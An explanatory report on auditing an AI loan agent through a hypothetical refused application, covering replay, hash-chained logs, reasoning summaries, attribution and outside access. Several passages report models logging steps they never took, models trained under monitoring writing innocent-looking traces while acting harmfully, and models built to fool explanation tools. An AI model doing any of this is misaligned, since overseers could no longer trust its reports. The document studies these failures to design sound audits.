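Judging by the prototype's own records, the questions seem to have been fairly easy, too. One of the ten records, which Chernov describes in detail, contained three of the seven parts in full, three partially, and nothing about the circumstances at the time, yet it still scored six out of six. None of the questions tests whether the system had its facts right, which was the problem in Byrne's case. Re-deriving a decision has the same limit. It shows that the choice follows from the recorded ranking and policy results, and it would succeed even if those were wrong.

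Chernov's first format for rules allowed one comparison per rule, such as "debt ratio at most 0.40", and could express only 3 of the 49 policies. Most real policies apply to every item in a list, for example every program in a package, and the format covered 28 after Chernov added rules of that kind. This result is less prominent in the paper but may matter more to a lender, because "Count the income on every pay slip" is also a rule about a list. Larkfield's record has no place for such a rule, so it shows the ratio test that Byrne failed but not the income rule that the agent may have broken.

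Larkfield would also struggle to fill in the rejected options honestly. Chernov's system compares a definite list of options, whereas a language model may decline without weighing any others. The surrounding software can record that approval would have broken the debt rule, but not why the agent didn't refer the file to staff, so that entry is null. Larkfield could ask the model for a reason, but the record should label the answer as the model's statement.

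### What replay can prove

Auditors use "replay" for two different operations, which *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. In the first, a program reloads the stored record and checks it without running the agent again. In the second, the agent repeats the whole task and the auditor compares the results. In the paper's tests, the first took about 1.3 milliseconds and the second almost 17 seconds.

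The first kind of replay can check much of Byrne's refusal. The auditor can divide 1,290 by 3,000 and get 43%. If Larkfield has kept version 9.1 of the scoring model, the auditor can feed it the stored figures and should get 17% again, because that model is a fixed formula. Applying the two limits then gives a pass and a fail. If any step comes out differently, the record is wrong or incomplete, or Larkfield ran different software from what it named. If every step matches, the auditor has established that the decline follows from an income of €3,000. The replay does not show why the agent chose €3,000, since a language model chose that figure.

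Running the language model again may produce a different figure. A model writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gave "3,000" a 70% chance and "3,400" a 30% chance, about three reruns in ten would approve the loan. Developers can fix the random choices with a number called a seed, or set the software to always pick the most likely piece. But OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

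Part of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such operations for each word, and their order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling at the time. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output depends on that word.

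The supplier may also have replaced the model since March, and Larkfield can't rerun the old version unless the supplier still offers it. The credit agency may have updated Byrne's report, but Larkfield can give the agent the stored report instead of requesting a new one. Hu and colleagues' reruns matched on all 128 records in their main test, but the programs they reran were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

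A single rerun therefore proves little about Byrne's case. A hundred reruns with the stored inputs would be more useful. If the agent left out the second job in 96 of them, Larkfield would have a systematic fault and probably many more wrong refusals. If it did so in two, Byrne was unlucky. Either result would show how the agent tends to behave under the test conditions, but not what happened inside the model on 12 March.

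### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Everything so far assumes that nobody has changed the record since the software wrote it in March. Larkfield has a motive to change it, because a record showing that Byrne sent only one pay slip would end her complaint.

The usual protection starts with a hash function, a formula that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the function Hu and colleagues use, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same code, and changing one digit in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

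A separate code for each entry would not be enough, because someone could delete an entry together with its code. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous code in each new one. In this sketch, H stands for the hash function:

```
entry 1  "two pay slips received"     code 1 = H(entry 1)
entry 2  "credit report returned"     code 2 = H(code 1, entry 2)
entry 3  "income set to 3000"         code 3 = H(code 2, entry 3)
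entry 4  "application declined"       code 4 = H(code 3, entry 4)
```

If someone at Larkfield changes entry 1 to "one pay slip received", code 1 no longer matches the entry. If they also replace code 1, code 2 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the chain. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

But a person with full control of the log can recalculate all the codes in a fraction of a second and produce a new, consistent chain. The chain protects Byrne only if someone outside Larkfield already holds a copy of code 4. Larkfield could send its latest code to an auditor every night. The auditor would learn nothing about any applicant from the code, but could use it to detect later changes to anything it covers.

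### Checking one record among a million

A chain is slow to check. To connect Byrne's entries to the code that the auditor holds, Larkfield has to supply data for every later entry in the log, possibly millions. A Merkle tree reduces this to a handful of codes.

Byrne's decision record might be the third of eight. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single code, called the root, remains.

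```
                        root
               /                   \
          H1234                     H5678
         /     \                   /     \
      H12       H34             H56       H78
     /   \     /   \           /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4         H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Larkfield sent the root to the auditor in March. In September it hands over Byrne's record with the codes H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor then does four calculations.

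1. Hash Byrne's record to get H3.
2. Combine H3 with H4 and hash them to get H34.
3. Combine H12 with H34 and hash them to get H1234.
4. Combine H1234 with H5678 and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the root from March, Byrne's record was in the tree then and has not changed since. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different result, and Larkfield has no practical way to invent three codes that would hide the difference.

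Each doubling of the number of records adds one code to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a million records needs about twenty codes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The auditor also sees no other applicant's file, only codes derived from those files. Someone who could guess the full contents of a record could hash the guess and look for a match, but adding a long random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

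Larkfield can also use the tree to prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on such proofs, and Hu and colleagues list it among the earlier work behind their method. Public logs also guard against another trick, in which Larkfield keeps two trees and sends one root to its auditor and another to the regulator. Every record would check out for both of them, and they would discover the trick only by comparing roots.

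Codes for separate items don't show that the items belong together. Hu and colleagues tested this by moving genuine pieces between records, for example attaching a statement from one run to another run's evidence. When a record contained a citation and a log with no cryptographic link between them, checks caught 18% of the swapped statements. Giving the two a shared run number raised that to 23%. Hashing the statement, its source and the log together raised it to 99%. Larkfield should therefore hash Byrne's whole record as one unit, including the hashes of the pay slips in separate storage, so that nobody can substitute another applicant's slip.

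### What hashes do not catch

Hash chains and Merkle trees detect changes to what the log contains. They have nothing to compare when the trouble lies elsewhere.

The easiest change to miss is the deletion of the last entries. If a chain has eight entries and someone deletes the last two, the remaining six still form a valid chain. Larkfield might do this if the last entries showed that an officer had noticed the second pay slip and closed the file anyway. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge this limit in *PerceptFence*, a prototype privacy filter for screen-sharing assistants. Its hash-chained log detects changes to the entries it retains, but it doesn't prove that the log is complete, because entries may have been lost in a crash or cut from the end. An outside auditor who holds the latest code and the number of entries can detect such a deletion. With nightly codes, however, entries made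 since the previous night are unprotected, so someone could have altered or deleted Byrne's 10:02 decision undetected for almost fourteen hours.

Events that were never logged leave no gap in the chain. OpenTelemetry's blog post *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty monitoring dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Similarly, the empty human_actions list in Byrne's record could mean that nobody reviewed the file or that the review screen failed to send its entries. Larkfield could tell these cases apart by making the review software write an entry at fixed intervals, even when there is nothing to report.

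An auditor needs a count from another source to find missing decisions. Larkfield's metrics show 12,400 decisions in the first quarter. If the credit agency billed Larkfield for 12,431 reports on loan applicants, the extra 31 need an explanation. Some may be repeat requests or abandoned applications, but hashing would not have revealed the discrepancy. Decision numbers can also help, as long as a separate program assigns each number before the agent starts work. A jump from 48212 to 48214 then shows that record 48213 is missing.

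False entries are the hardest of the three to find, because the hash protects a false entry as well as a true one. The entry "Income set to 3000" accurately records what the agent did, but the figure for Byrne's income is wrong. In tests by Hu and colleagues, structural checks rejected all 144 records whose structure someone had tampered with. A simple comparison of words, meant to test whether the cited source supported the claim, accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. They had expected this, so they keep the two kinds of check separate. An auditor of Byrne's file also has to make two checks, first confirming that the pay slips are the originals and then reading them to verify the income.

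Someone can also write a false entry on purpose. If they recorded that a loan officer approved the refusal, the entry would pass every hash check even if the officer was on holiday that day and never approved it.

### Why the agent must not write its own record

If Larkfield's agent can write directly to the log, the log contains whatever the agent sends. If the agent misreads a file, it will record the misreading as fact, and if it skips a required check, it could still record the check as done. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since language models sometimes report steps they did not take.

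Salesforce's *Decision Explainer APIs* use the same resource to create and retrieve log entries, leaving customers to decide which program writes them. If the application that makes a decision also writes the explanation, the entry gives an auditor only the application's own account. To avoid this, a customer would have to arrange for another program to write the explanation.

One way to do that is to place a gateway, a separate program, between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a credit report, the gateway records the request, passes it on, records the reply and returns it to the agent. Only the gateway has permission to add log entries, and nobody has permission to change or delete them. The agent could still misdescribe the credit report in its reasoning, but the log would contain the actual report beside the description. The gateway records only what passes through it,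 so Larkfield also has to block every other route from the agent to its tools.

This only moves the trust to another program. Hu and colleagues assume that the program running the agent and the program recording its observations both work as specified while the agent is running, and their hashes protect the record only afterward. Larkfield owns its gateway, and an employee with enough access could alter it. An outside auditor can reduce the risk by holding the roots and checking a sample of entries against records that Larkfield doesn't control, such as the credit agency's log of requests or the pay slips in Byrne's own email account.

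No such check exists for the reasoning field. A gateway can show that the model's supplier returned a certain text, either the raw trace or a summary, at 10:02:31, and a hash can show that nobody has edited it since. But the model is still the only source for the text's account of how the model reached €3,000.

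## What a request for reasoning returns

When the complaints officer requested the reasoning behind Nora Byrne's refusal, the reply contained three sentences labelled "summary". A different supplier or setting could have returned a page of working, a string of unreadable characters or nothing.

Suppose the agent's raw trace from March read like this:

```
Form lists two employers. Slip 1: 3,000. Slip 2: 400, café, hours
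vary. Guide passage 12: leave out casual earnings. Is this casual?
Form says permanent. Only one slip though. Leave it out, use 3,000.
1,290 / 3,000 = 43%. Over 40. Could refer to staff, not required.
Decline.
```

The officer would learn that the agent had read the second pay slip, hesitated over it and applied the lending guide. The summary left out everything the officer needed and gave only the €3,000, the 43% and the 40% limit. It would have been just as accurate if the agent had instead written that applicants from Byrne's address often default and had chosen the lower income for that reason.

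| What the field holds | What the officer sees | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The working above | The agent's model, before the decision |
| Reasoning summary | Three sentences on the debt ratio | Usually a second model, from the raw trace |
| Nothing | An empty field | – |
| Encrypted copy | "Qm7xT0vLe..." | The agent's model, with the text then locked by the supplier |
| Later account | "I declined the application because..." | A model answering a new question in September |
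| Feature attribution | "Income added 6 points of risk, debts added 3" | Software that tests the scoring model |
| Counterfactual | "Approved if monthly income were €225 higher" | Software that tests the rules or the scoring model |

### What providers return

According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A developer can choose either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The empty field is the default on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Its main benefit is that the answer starts to arrive sooner. If Larkfield's supplier had the same default and an engineer left it unchanged, the officer would have had no summary to read.

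OpenAI also doesn't expose the raw reasoning of models that customers can reach only through its own service. Developers get a summary only if they request one, and for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes a similar arrangement, with summaries off by default. All three companies charge for the full hidden reasoning, whatever the customer sees.

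Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so a company can run such a model on its own machines and keep everything the model writes. DeepSeek showed users the full chain of thought of its open-weight R1 model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), a guide to its own open-weight models, describes a reply with separate fields for the raw trace and a summary. OpenAI advises developers not to show end users the raw trace because it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. With such a model, Larkfield could send Byrne a summary and keep the trace for its auditor.

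| Models | Readable reasoning by default | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recent Claude models | None; summary on request | Not offered |
| OpenAI's hosted models | None; summary on request | Not offered |
| Google's Gemini 3 and 2.5 | None; summary on request | Not offered |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | Depends on who runs the model | Available |

### What an empty field means

An empty reasoning field could mean that the model did no reasoning, or that it did plenty and nobody asked for a summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) shows a model responding to a request for a joke with an empty summary, although 128 of the 148 tokens (short pieces of text) it produced were hidden reasoning. The developer had not requested a summary. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, prints a sample in which the developer did request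 one, but the field is still empty and the count of reasoning tokens is zero.

Larkfield should therefore store the token count with every decision. If Byrne's record showed an empty field and 1,800 reasoning tokens, the officer would know that the model had produced reasoning but Larkfield had no readable copy of it.

Microsoft warns that some steps or requests will come back without a reasoning summary even when the setting is on. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported a single reply from August 2025 with twelve empty summaries. The report concerned an older model, and one user's complaint can't show how often this happened.

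An auditor could misread two other things in replies from Anthropic's models. When Anthropic's safety systems withhold part of the reasoning, the reply contains a different type of block with no readable text. Software that saves only the ordinary reasoning blocks will drop these without warning, and the record will look complete. Some recent models also write progress updates between tool calls, such as "Read both pay slips, now checking the debt ratio". These are written for whoever is watching, not as reasoning, but when a developer asks for summaries, the updates and the reasoning arrive in the same form and can't be told apart.

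### What an encrypted copy is good for

Providers return encrypted reasoning so that a model can continue where it left off. When Larkfield's agent requests a credit report, the model stops. Larkfield's software then sends back the report along with the encrypted reasoning, which the provider decrypts for the model to use. Larkfield can't read the reasoning, and Anthropic tells developers not to try to interpret the field that contains it.

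Even so, Larkfield has a reason to keep the encrypted reasoning, because it may hold the only surviving copy. When a customer forbids OpenAI to retain its data, OpenAI decrypts the reasoning only in memory and never writes it to disk. If Larkfield stored its copy in Byrne's record and hashed it with the rest, a court might later order the supplier to decrypt it. This would work only if the supplier still had the key, and the providers' documentation doesn't describe a decryption service for auditors.

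The encrypted copy can also provide a limited check on the input. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's API discards encrypted reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it, and reports the mismatch. In principle, an auditor could have Larkfield resend Byrne's stored file with the encrypted reasoning from March and see whether the API reports a mismatch. But deleting a whole item doesn't by itself trigger the check. If Larkfield's software had sent each pay slip as a separate item, someone could remove the second slip from the stored file and the API might not report it. OpenAI discards mismatched reasoning partly to stop copying, and didn't design the feature as an audit tool.

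### How closely a summary follows the trace

Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning. A customer can't check this without the raw trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a 2025 post from the US-based Social Science Research Council, objected that no tool existed for assessing how faithful summaries are to the full text.

The encryption has proved imperfect, and *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) has since compared 33 hidden traces with the summaries customers saw. Eighteen traces came from Claude Opus 4.8 and fifteen from GPT-5.6 Sol, all on problems from a mathematics competition. For Claude models, the summaries were about a fifth as long as the traces. The paper also reports oddities that it considers consistent with a less capable model summarising the work of a more capable one.

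In nine of the eighteen Claude traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. This matters to an auditor because the model may have written the derivation to fit an answer it already had. A summary that kept the derivation but left out the early answer would hide that order, even if every sentence in it were true.

Thirty-three traces on mathematics problems are too few to estimate how often summaries go wrong, and the paper used only traces whose length came within 5% of the provider's count. No published measurement appears to cover business decisions such as loans. A loan file may be easier to summarise than a proof, but it gives the summariser more chances to drop a detail that looks minor, such as a €400 pay slip.

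A summariser can filter a reasoning trace as well as shorten it. In its own products, OpenAI has the summariser model review the trace and block harmful content. That is sensible for the public, but an auditor investigating misconduct may need the passages that such a filter removes.

### Asking the model to explain itself later

The officer could also send the model Byrne's file in September and ask why it declined her. The model has no memory of its March decision, so it would write the most likely explanation, perhaps that the café job looked casual. If the supplier had replaced the model since March, the explanation would come from a model that had never handled the application.

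Access to its reasoning trace may not help a model explain its decision much better. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) finds that models don't acknowledge the influence of reasoning in their own traces, although it did affect their answers. An explanation given afterwards is therefore weak evidence of what caused the decision, even if it sounds sensible.

Asking a model to include its reasoning in its answer as it makes a decision can conflict with providers' rules. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic may refuse requests that try to elicit the model's internal reasoning in its reply, and it labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". Microsoft warns that customers who try to extract raw reasoning by any means other than the summary setting may breach its acceptable-use policy and may have their service slowed or suspended.

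These rules can catch people who want an explanation for legitimate reasons. In *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP*, a GitHub discussion, a customer says Microsoft warned them about copying the model. The customer had built an internal tool that displayed reasoning steps because staff in regulated work needed to see why the model had reached a conclusion. The account is one-sided and unconfirmed, but the conflict is plausible because a prompt written for an auditor can look much like one written to copy the model.

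Larkfield could avoid most of this by asking for facts instead of thoughts. It could require the agent to fill in a short form with every decision, listing the income sources it counted, those it left out and the guide passage it applied. The entry "Left out: pay_slip_2" would have shown the officer the error. It would still be the model's own statement, but the officer could check it against the file. The software could also send any application with a left-out pay slip to a member of staff before the letter went out.

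### Why providers withhold the trace

OpenAI's current guide most openly cites copying as the reason for withholding raw reasoning. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a raw trace is especially useful for this because it contains the working as well as the answer. OpenAI removes reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or organisation, and calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation". Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries, but doesn't specify the kinds of misuse. OpenAI's 2025 guide cites safety.

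Another reason, as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* recounts, was OpenAI's fear that if everyone could read its models' thoughts, it would come under pressure to train the models not to write embarrassing ones. A model trained that way might keep behaving badly but stop writing about it, and the trace would lose its value as a warning. Some experimental evidence supports this fear. According to *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Baker and colleagues showed in 2025 that models whose chains of thought were monitored during training can write innocent-looking traces while doing something harmful.

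*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* argues for different levels of disclosure. Companies that use AI in critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. The providers' reasons for withholding traces are much weaker against this proposal than against publishing every trace. An auditor who reads fifty of Larkfield's traces under a confidentiality agreement has too little text to train a competing model. Harmful content is a reason to keep traces from the public, but auditors in many fields already handle unpleasant material. Developers already give some outside evaluators raw traces under such agreements.

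The worry about training pressure is harder to dismiss, because fining companies for what their models wrote in traces would give them a strong reason to clean up the writing. A regulator could reduce that risk by penalising harmful decisions and treating the trace only as evidence about them. Larkfield, though, rents its model and has little power to obtain traces from its supplier. For now, it can realistically either store the summaries and encrypted copies or switch to an open-weight model.

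### Dividing a score among its inputs

Byrne's 17% default risk came from the scoring model, which produces no text. If the officer asks for its reasoning, software has to calculate an explanation by testing how the score changes with different inputs. A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs, or features, by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant.

Suppose the model uses only two figures, an applicant's monthly income and what they would pay each month on debts, and that Larkfield's averages for these are €4,500 and €1,000. The software runs the model on every combination of Byrne's figures and the average ones.

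| Monthly income | Monthly debt payments | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| €4,500 (average) | €1,000 (average) | 8% |
| €3,000 (Byrne) | €1,000 (average) | 12% |
| €4,500 (average) | €1,290 (Byrne) | 9% |
| €3,000 (Byrne) | €1,290 (Byrne) | 17% |

Byrne's risk is 9 points above the average, and the software has to divide those points between income and debts. If it changes the income first, the risk rises by 4 points, and changing the debts then adds 5. If it changes the debts first, they add only 1 point and the income adds 8. The order matters because debts are more dangerous on a low income. A common solution is to average over all the orders, which gives income (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points and debts (5 + 1) / 2 = 3. These averages are called Shapley values, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in the 1950s to divide the gains from cooperation. Ten features have 3,628,800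 possible orders, so practical tools use shortcuts or estimates.

The answer also depends on the reference applicant. Larkfield could instead compare Byrne with people on similar pay, who earn €3,200 and would pay €700 on debts. Suppose the model gives them a risk of 9%, which rises to 10% with Byrne's income alone and to 15% with her debts alone. The same method now assigns 1.5 points to income and 6.5 to debts. Income was twice as important as debts in the first calculation and is less than a quarter as important in this one, although the model and the applicant are the same. A lender that must state its principal reason, as American lenders must, could choose the comparison that produces the reason it prefers.

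*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular attribution methods on the same predictions and found that they often ranked the features differently. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper had often run into such conflicts, and they had no agreed way of settling them.

A dishonest lender could also build a model to deceive an attribution tool. Many of these tools work by making up applicants who resemble the real one and recording how the model scores them. The invented applicants often have odd combinations of features, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues tested two widely used tools in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built models that decided real cases purely by race or gender but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked invented. The tools often reported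 the harmless feature as the most important. An auditor can't detect this from the attributions alone, but has a good chance of detecting it by submitting realistic applications that differ only in gender.

Accurate attributions can also mislead if the interface uses them to answer the wrong question. Byrne's score of 17% passed the scoring model's 20% cut-off, and the debt-ratio rule caused her refusal. A breakdown of that score might be correct, but it wouldn't explain why she was refused.

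### Finding what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, usually the smallest one the software can find. Under the debt-ratio rule, Byrne needed an income of €3,225 a month, €225 more than Larkfield counted. For a complicated scoring model, the software changes the inputs little by little until the score crosses the cut-off.

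Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual by entering the changed figures, which is an advantage over an attribution. But a counterfactual that is true of one step may be false of the whole decision. Suppose Larkfield had tightened its risk cut-off from 20% to 15%, and the scoring model would put Byrne at 15% if she earned €3,200. The software could correctly report that €200 more a month would get her past the scoring model. If she reapplied with exactly that increase, Larkfield would refuse her again because her debt ratio would be 40.3%. The software therefore has to run every step of the decision. At Larkfield, one step is a language model that may read the same pay slips differently each time, so a counterfactual that involves the agent's judgement is only a statement about how often the outcome would change.

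Most refusals also have more than one counterfactual, and the lender chooses which to send. Byrne would have passed with €225 more income, or with debt payments €90 lower, since €1,200 is 40% of €3,000. A letter about income would alert her that Larkfield had left out her second job. After a letter about debts, she might apply for a smaller loan and never learn of the error.

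## Who may see what, and what each level of access can establish

The record of Nora Byrne's refusal contains her pay slips and debts, Larkfield's lending limits and an account of how a supplier's model reasoned. No single user of the audit interface needs all of it, so Larkfield has to decide who may see which parts. That decision also limits what each user can find out. Byrne can spot a wrong income figure in her own letter, but only someone who can search other people's files can tell how many applicants had the same problem.

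### Permissions inside the interface

The simplest method is to give each user a role, such as complaints officer or internal auditor, and attach a list of permitted calls to each role. Roles alone are too coarse for personal files, because a complaints officer whose role permits `GET /decisions` could read all 12,400 decisions from the first quarter, including those about neighbours and relatives.

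Larkfield can narrow this with attribute-based rules, which also take account of the file and the circumstances of the request:

```
allow "read decision record"
  if  user.role = "complaints_officer"
  and decision.complaint = "open"
  and decision.assigned_to = user.id
```

Under this rule, officer 07 could not have opened Byrne's file in April. The officer gained access in September, when Byrne complained and Larkfield assigned the case, and will lose it when the complaint ends.

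The interface recognises a user by a token, a string of characters that accompanies every call. A token for an outside auditor might carry these limits:

```
{ "user": "outside_auditor_02",
  "may": ["decisions:read", "reasoning:read", "metrics:read"],
  "product": "personal_loan",
  "decided_between": ["2026-01-01", "2026-03-31"],
  "expires": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z" }
```

Anyone who steals the token can use it until it expires, so narrow limits reduce the damage. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March. The key gave access only to public models. The attackers used a substantial amount of credit, but METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

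The auditor's token doesn't include the right to submit corrections, because an auditor who changed Byrne's income would later be checking their own work. Larkfield should also separate submitting a correction from approving it, since an officer who could do both could turn a friend's refusal into a loan. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists separation of duties among the controls that other industries already use with auditors, along with temporary accounts that expire automatically and access only to the information a role requires.

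### Hiding personal data without spoiling the evidence

An auditor who wants to know how often the agent ignored a second job needs the number of pay slips, their amounts and the income the agent used, but not applicants' names. Larkfield can replace each name with a code that stays the same across files, so two applications from one person remain linked.

Identifying details are harder to remove from free text. Byrne's raw trace mentions a €400 pay slip from a café, and a colleague who read it might recognise her even without her name. Removing details can also remove evidence. If Larkfield strips out every address, nobody can test whether the agent treats people at some addresses worse than others. To allow that test, Larkfield could replace each address with a broad district, or let the auditor run the comparison on the full data and receive only the totals.

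Redaction also interferes with the hash check. If the code for Byrne's record covers her name, a copy without the name produces a different code, and the auditor can't match it to the root from March. Larkfield can avoid this by hashing each field with its own random value and computing the record's code from those field codes. The auditor receives the readable fields and the codes for the hidden ones, and can still check the record against the root.

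Even totals can reveal the decision about one person. Suppose a metrics call covers 40 applicants who have two employers and returns 12 declines. The same call excluding Byrne's street covers 39 applicants and returns 11. Whoever made both calls knows that Larkfield declined her. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because both groups are large. Larkfield would have to restrict the filters or add a small random error to the totals.

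### Emergencies and the auditors' own queries

If the agent started refusing everyone on a Saturday night, the engineer on call might need to read files that their role doesn't normally let them open. Larkfield can allow this through emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. The engineer states a reason, the interface opens the files for an hour and alerts a manager, and somebody else reviews every file the engineer opened. Emergency access should never include the right to alter or delete log entries, because someone might most want to do so during an emergency.

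The interface should log the auditors' queries too, because auditors can also snoop. But these queries can reveal what the auditor suspects. If the outside auditor requests every refusal from Byrne's postal district, a lending manager who sees that query knows what the auditor is investigating and can prepare an explanation. Larkfield should therefore send the query log to its data protection officer, not to the team under audit.

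A reasonable set of permissions for the loan case might look like this:

| User | Decision records | Stated reasoning | Metrics | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending staff | Files they are handling | Summary | Own product | Approve those that others submit |
| Complaints officer | Files with an assigned, open complaint | Summary | Totals | Submit |
| Internal auditor | All files, names hidden by default | Everything Larkfield holds | All, by group | None |
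| Outside auditor | Any file in the agreed period, names hidden | Everything Larkfield holds | All, by group | None |
| Regulator | Any file on demand | Everything Larkfield holds | All, by group | None through the interface, but can order them |
| Byrne | Her own, without other people's data | A plain explanation | None | Submit for her own file |

The outside auditor's row matters most to the audit's value, because if Larkfield chose the files, it could leave out the awkward ones. "Everything Larkfield holds" excludes the raw trace, because the supplier doesn't return it to Larkfield.

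### What an auditor can learn from inputs and outputs alone

Suppose Larkfield gave the outside auditor only black-box access to the agent, and no records. The auditor could send 100 invented applications with a single pay slip for €3,400, then 100 copies that split the same income across two pay slips, for €3,000 and €400. If the agent approved 98 of the first set and 9 of the second, the auditor would have shown that the agent penalises second jobs. Larkfield couldn't dispute this by pointing to its policy or to the agent's stated reasons.

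It is much harder to show that a fault doesn't exist. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one in every 1,000 files, an auditor who tests 1,000 random files still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests, and the auditor would still have to recognise the mistake when it appeared.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that testing a system only from outside gives auditors a poor basis for predicting how it will behave on untested inputs, prevents them from examining its parts separately, and offers little help in fixing the problems it finds. Explanation tools that use only inputs and outputs are often unreliable, as the attacks on LIME and SHAP showed.

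White-box access removes some of these limits. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each input number would change the model's output. A program can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that its ordinary training hid. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material outside the model, such as its documentation, code, training data and internal test results.

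Their title is right about audits meant to certify a system as safe. But 200 invented applications can be enough to prove a fault, so the title claims too much if a reader takes it to mean that black-box tests prove nothing. White-box access also has limits. It gives an auditor a complete answer for Larkfield's scoring model, because that model is a formula. A large language model's weights are billions of numbers, and an auditor who has all of them still can't work out from them why the agent left out €400.

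### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't describe what that is in practice. Charnock and colleagues tried to define this access with three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
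|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Their black-box evaluators sometimes also see the model's chain of thought, which stretches the usual meaning of "black-box". Grey-box access means a limited view of the internals, which might include the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. In Byrne's case, an auditor with those probabilities could see how likely the agent was to write "3,000" or "3,400", which a black-box auditor would have to estimate from many reruns.

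Access to information such as the lending guide can matter more than access to the model. An auditor who read passage 12 of the guide would have a likely explanation for the missing €400 within minutes, while one who had the weights but not the guide might never find it.

Charnock and colleagues treat the time evaluators get as a separate matter. Some evaluators get no access before a model's release, and others get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, an evaluator can design new tests, fix faulty ones and repeat surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

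Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. This weakens the levels as a standard, because the code accepts any of the three as appropriate. On this reading, a developer could sometimes comply by offering black-box access and very little information. The scheme also concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. A lender's auditor can use its terms but needs records of past decisions, which no level of access to a model provides.

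### The bouncer problem

A service that people can reach only over a network can give a false reason for a single decision, and the person who receives it can't detect this. Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan proved this in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020). They compared such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour but tells him that his shoes break the dress code. The man can't catch the lie because he has never read the dress code and has seen only one decision.

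Suppose a lender may use some of an applicant's data (L), such as income and debts, but not the rest (D), such as ethnic origin. The lender's real rule, f(L, D), uses both. To hide this, the lender offers as its explanation another rule, g(L), which uses only the permitted data and gives the same result for this applicant. Such a rule always exists, because "refuse anyone with exactly this income and these debts" is one, and the lender can usually find one that sounds more sensible.

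Two answers can expose the lie if the applicants have identical permitted features and the lender approves one but refuses the other, because no rule of the form g(L) can account for both. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. An auditor can look for one by submitting the same file twice and changing only the ethnic origin, or only the address if the lender may be using it as a stand-in for ethnic origin.

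Finding such a pair takes many attempts, and Le Merrer and Trédan concluded that in practical settings the chance of spotting the lie this way is low. If the forbidden feature changes the outcome in 2% of files, a single pair has a 2% chance of exposing the lender, while 100 pairs based on different files have an 87% chance. An auditor can send 100 pairs, but Byrne has only one file and one address.

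Larkfield's agent might approve a file on one run and refuse it on another by chance, so one contradictory pair would prove nothing. The auditor would have to run each version many times and compare the approval rates.

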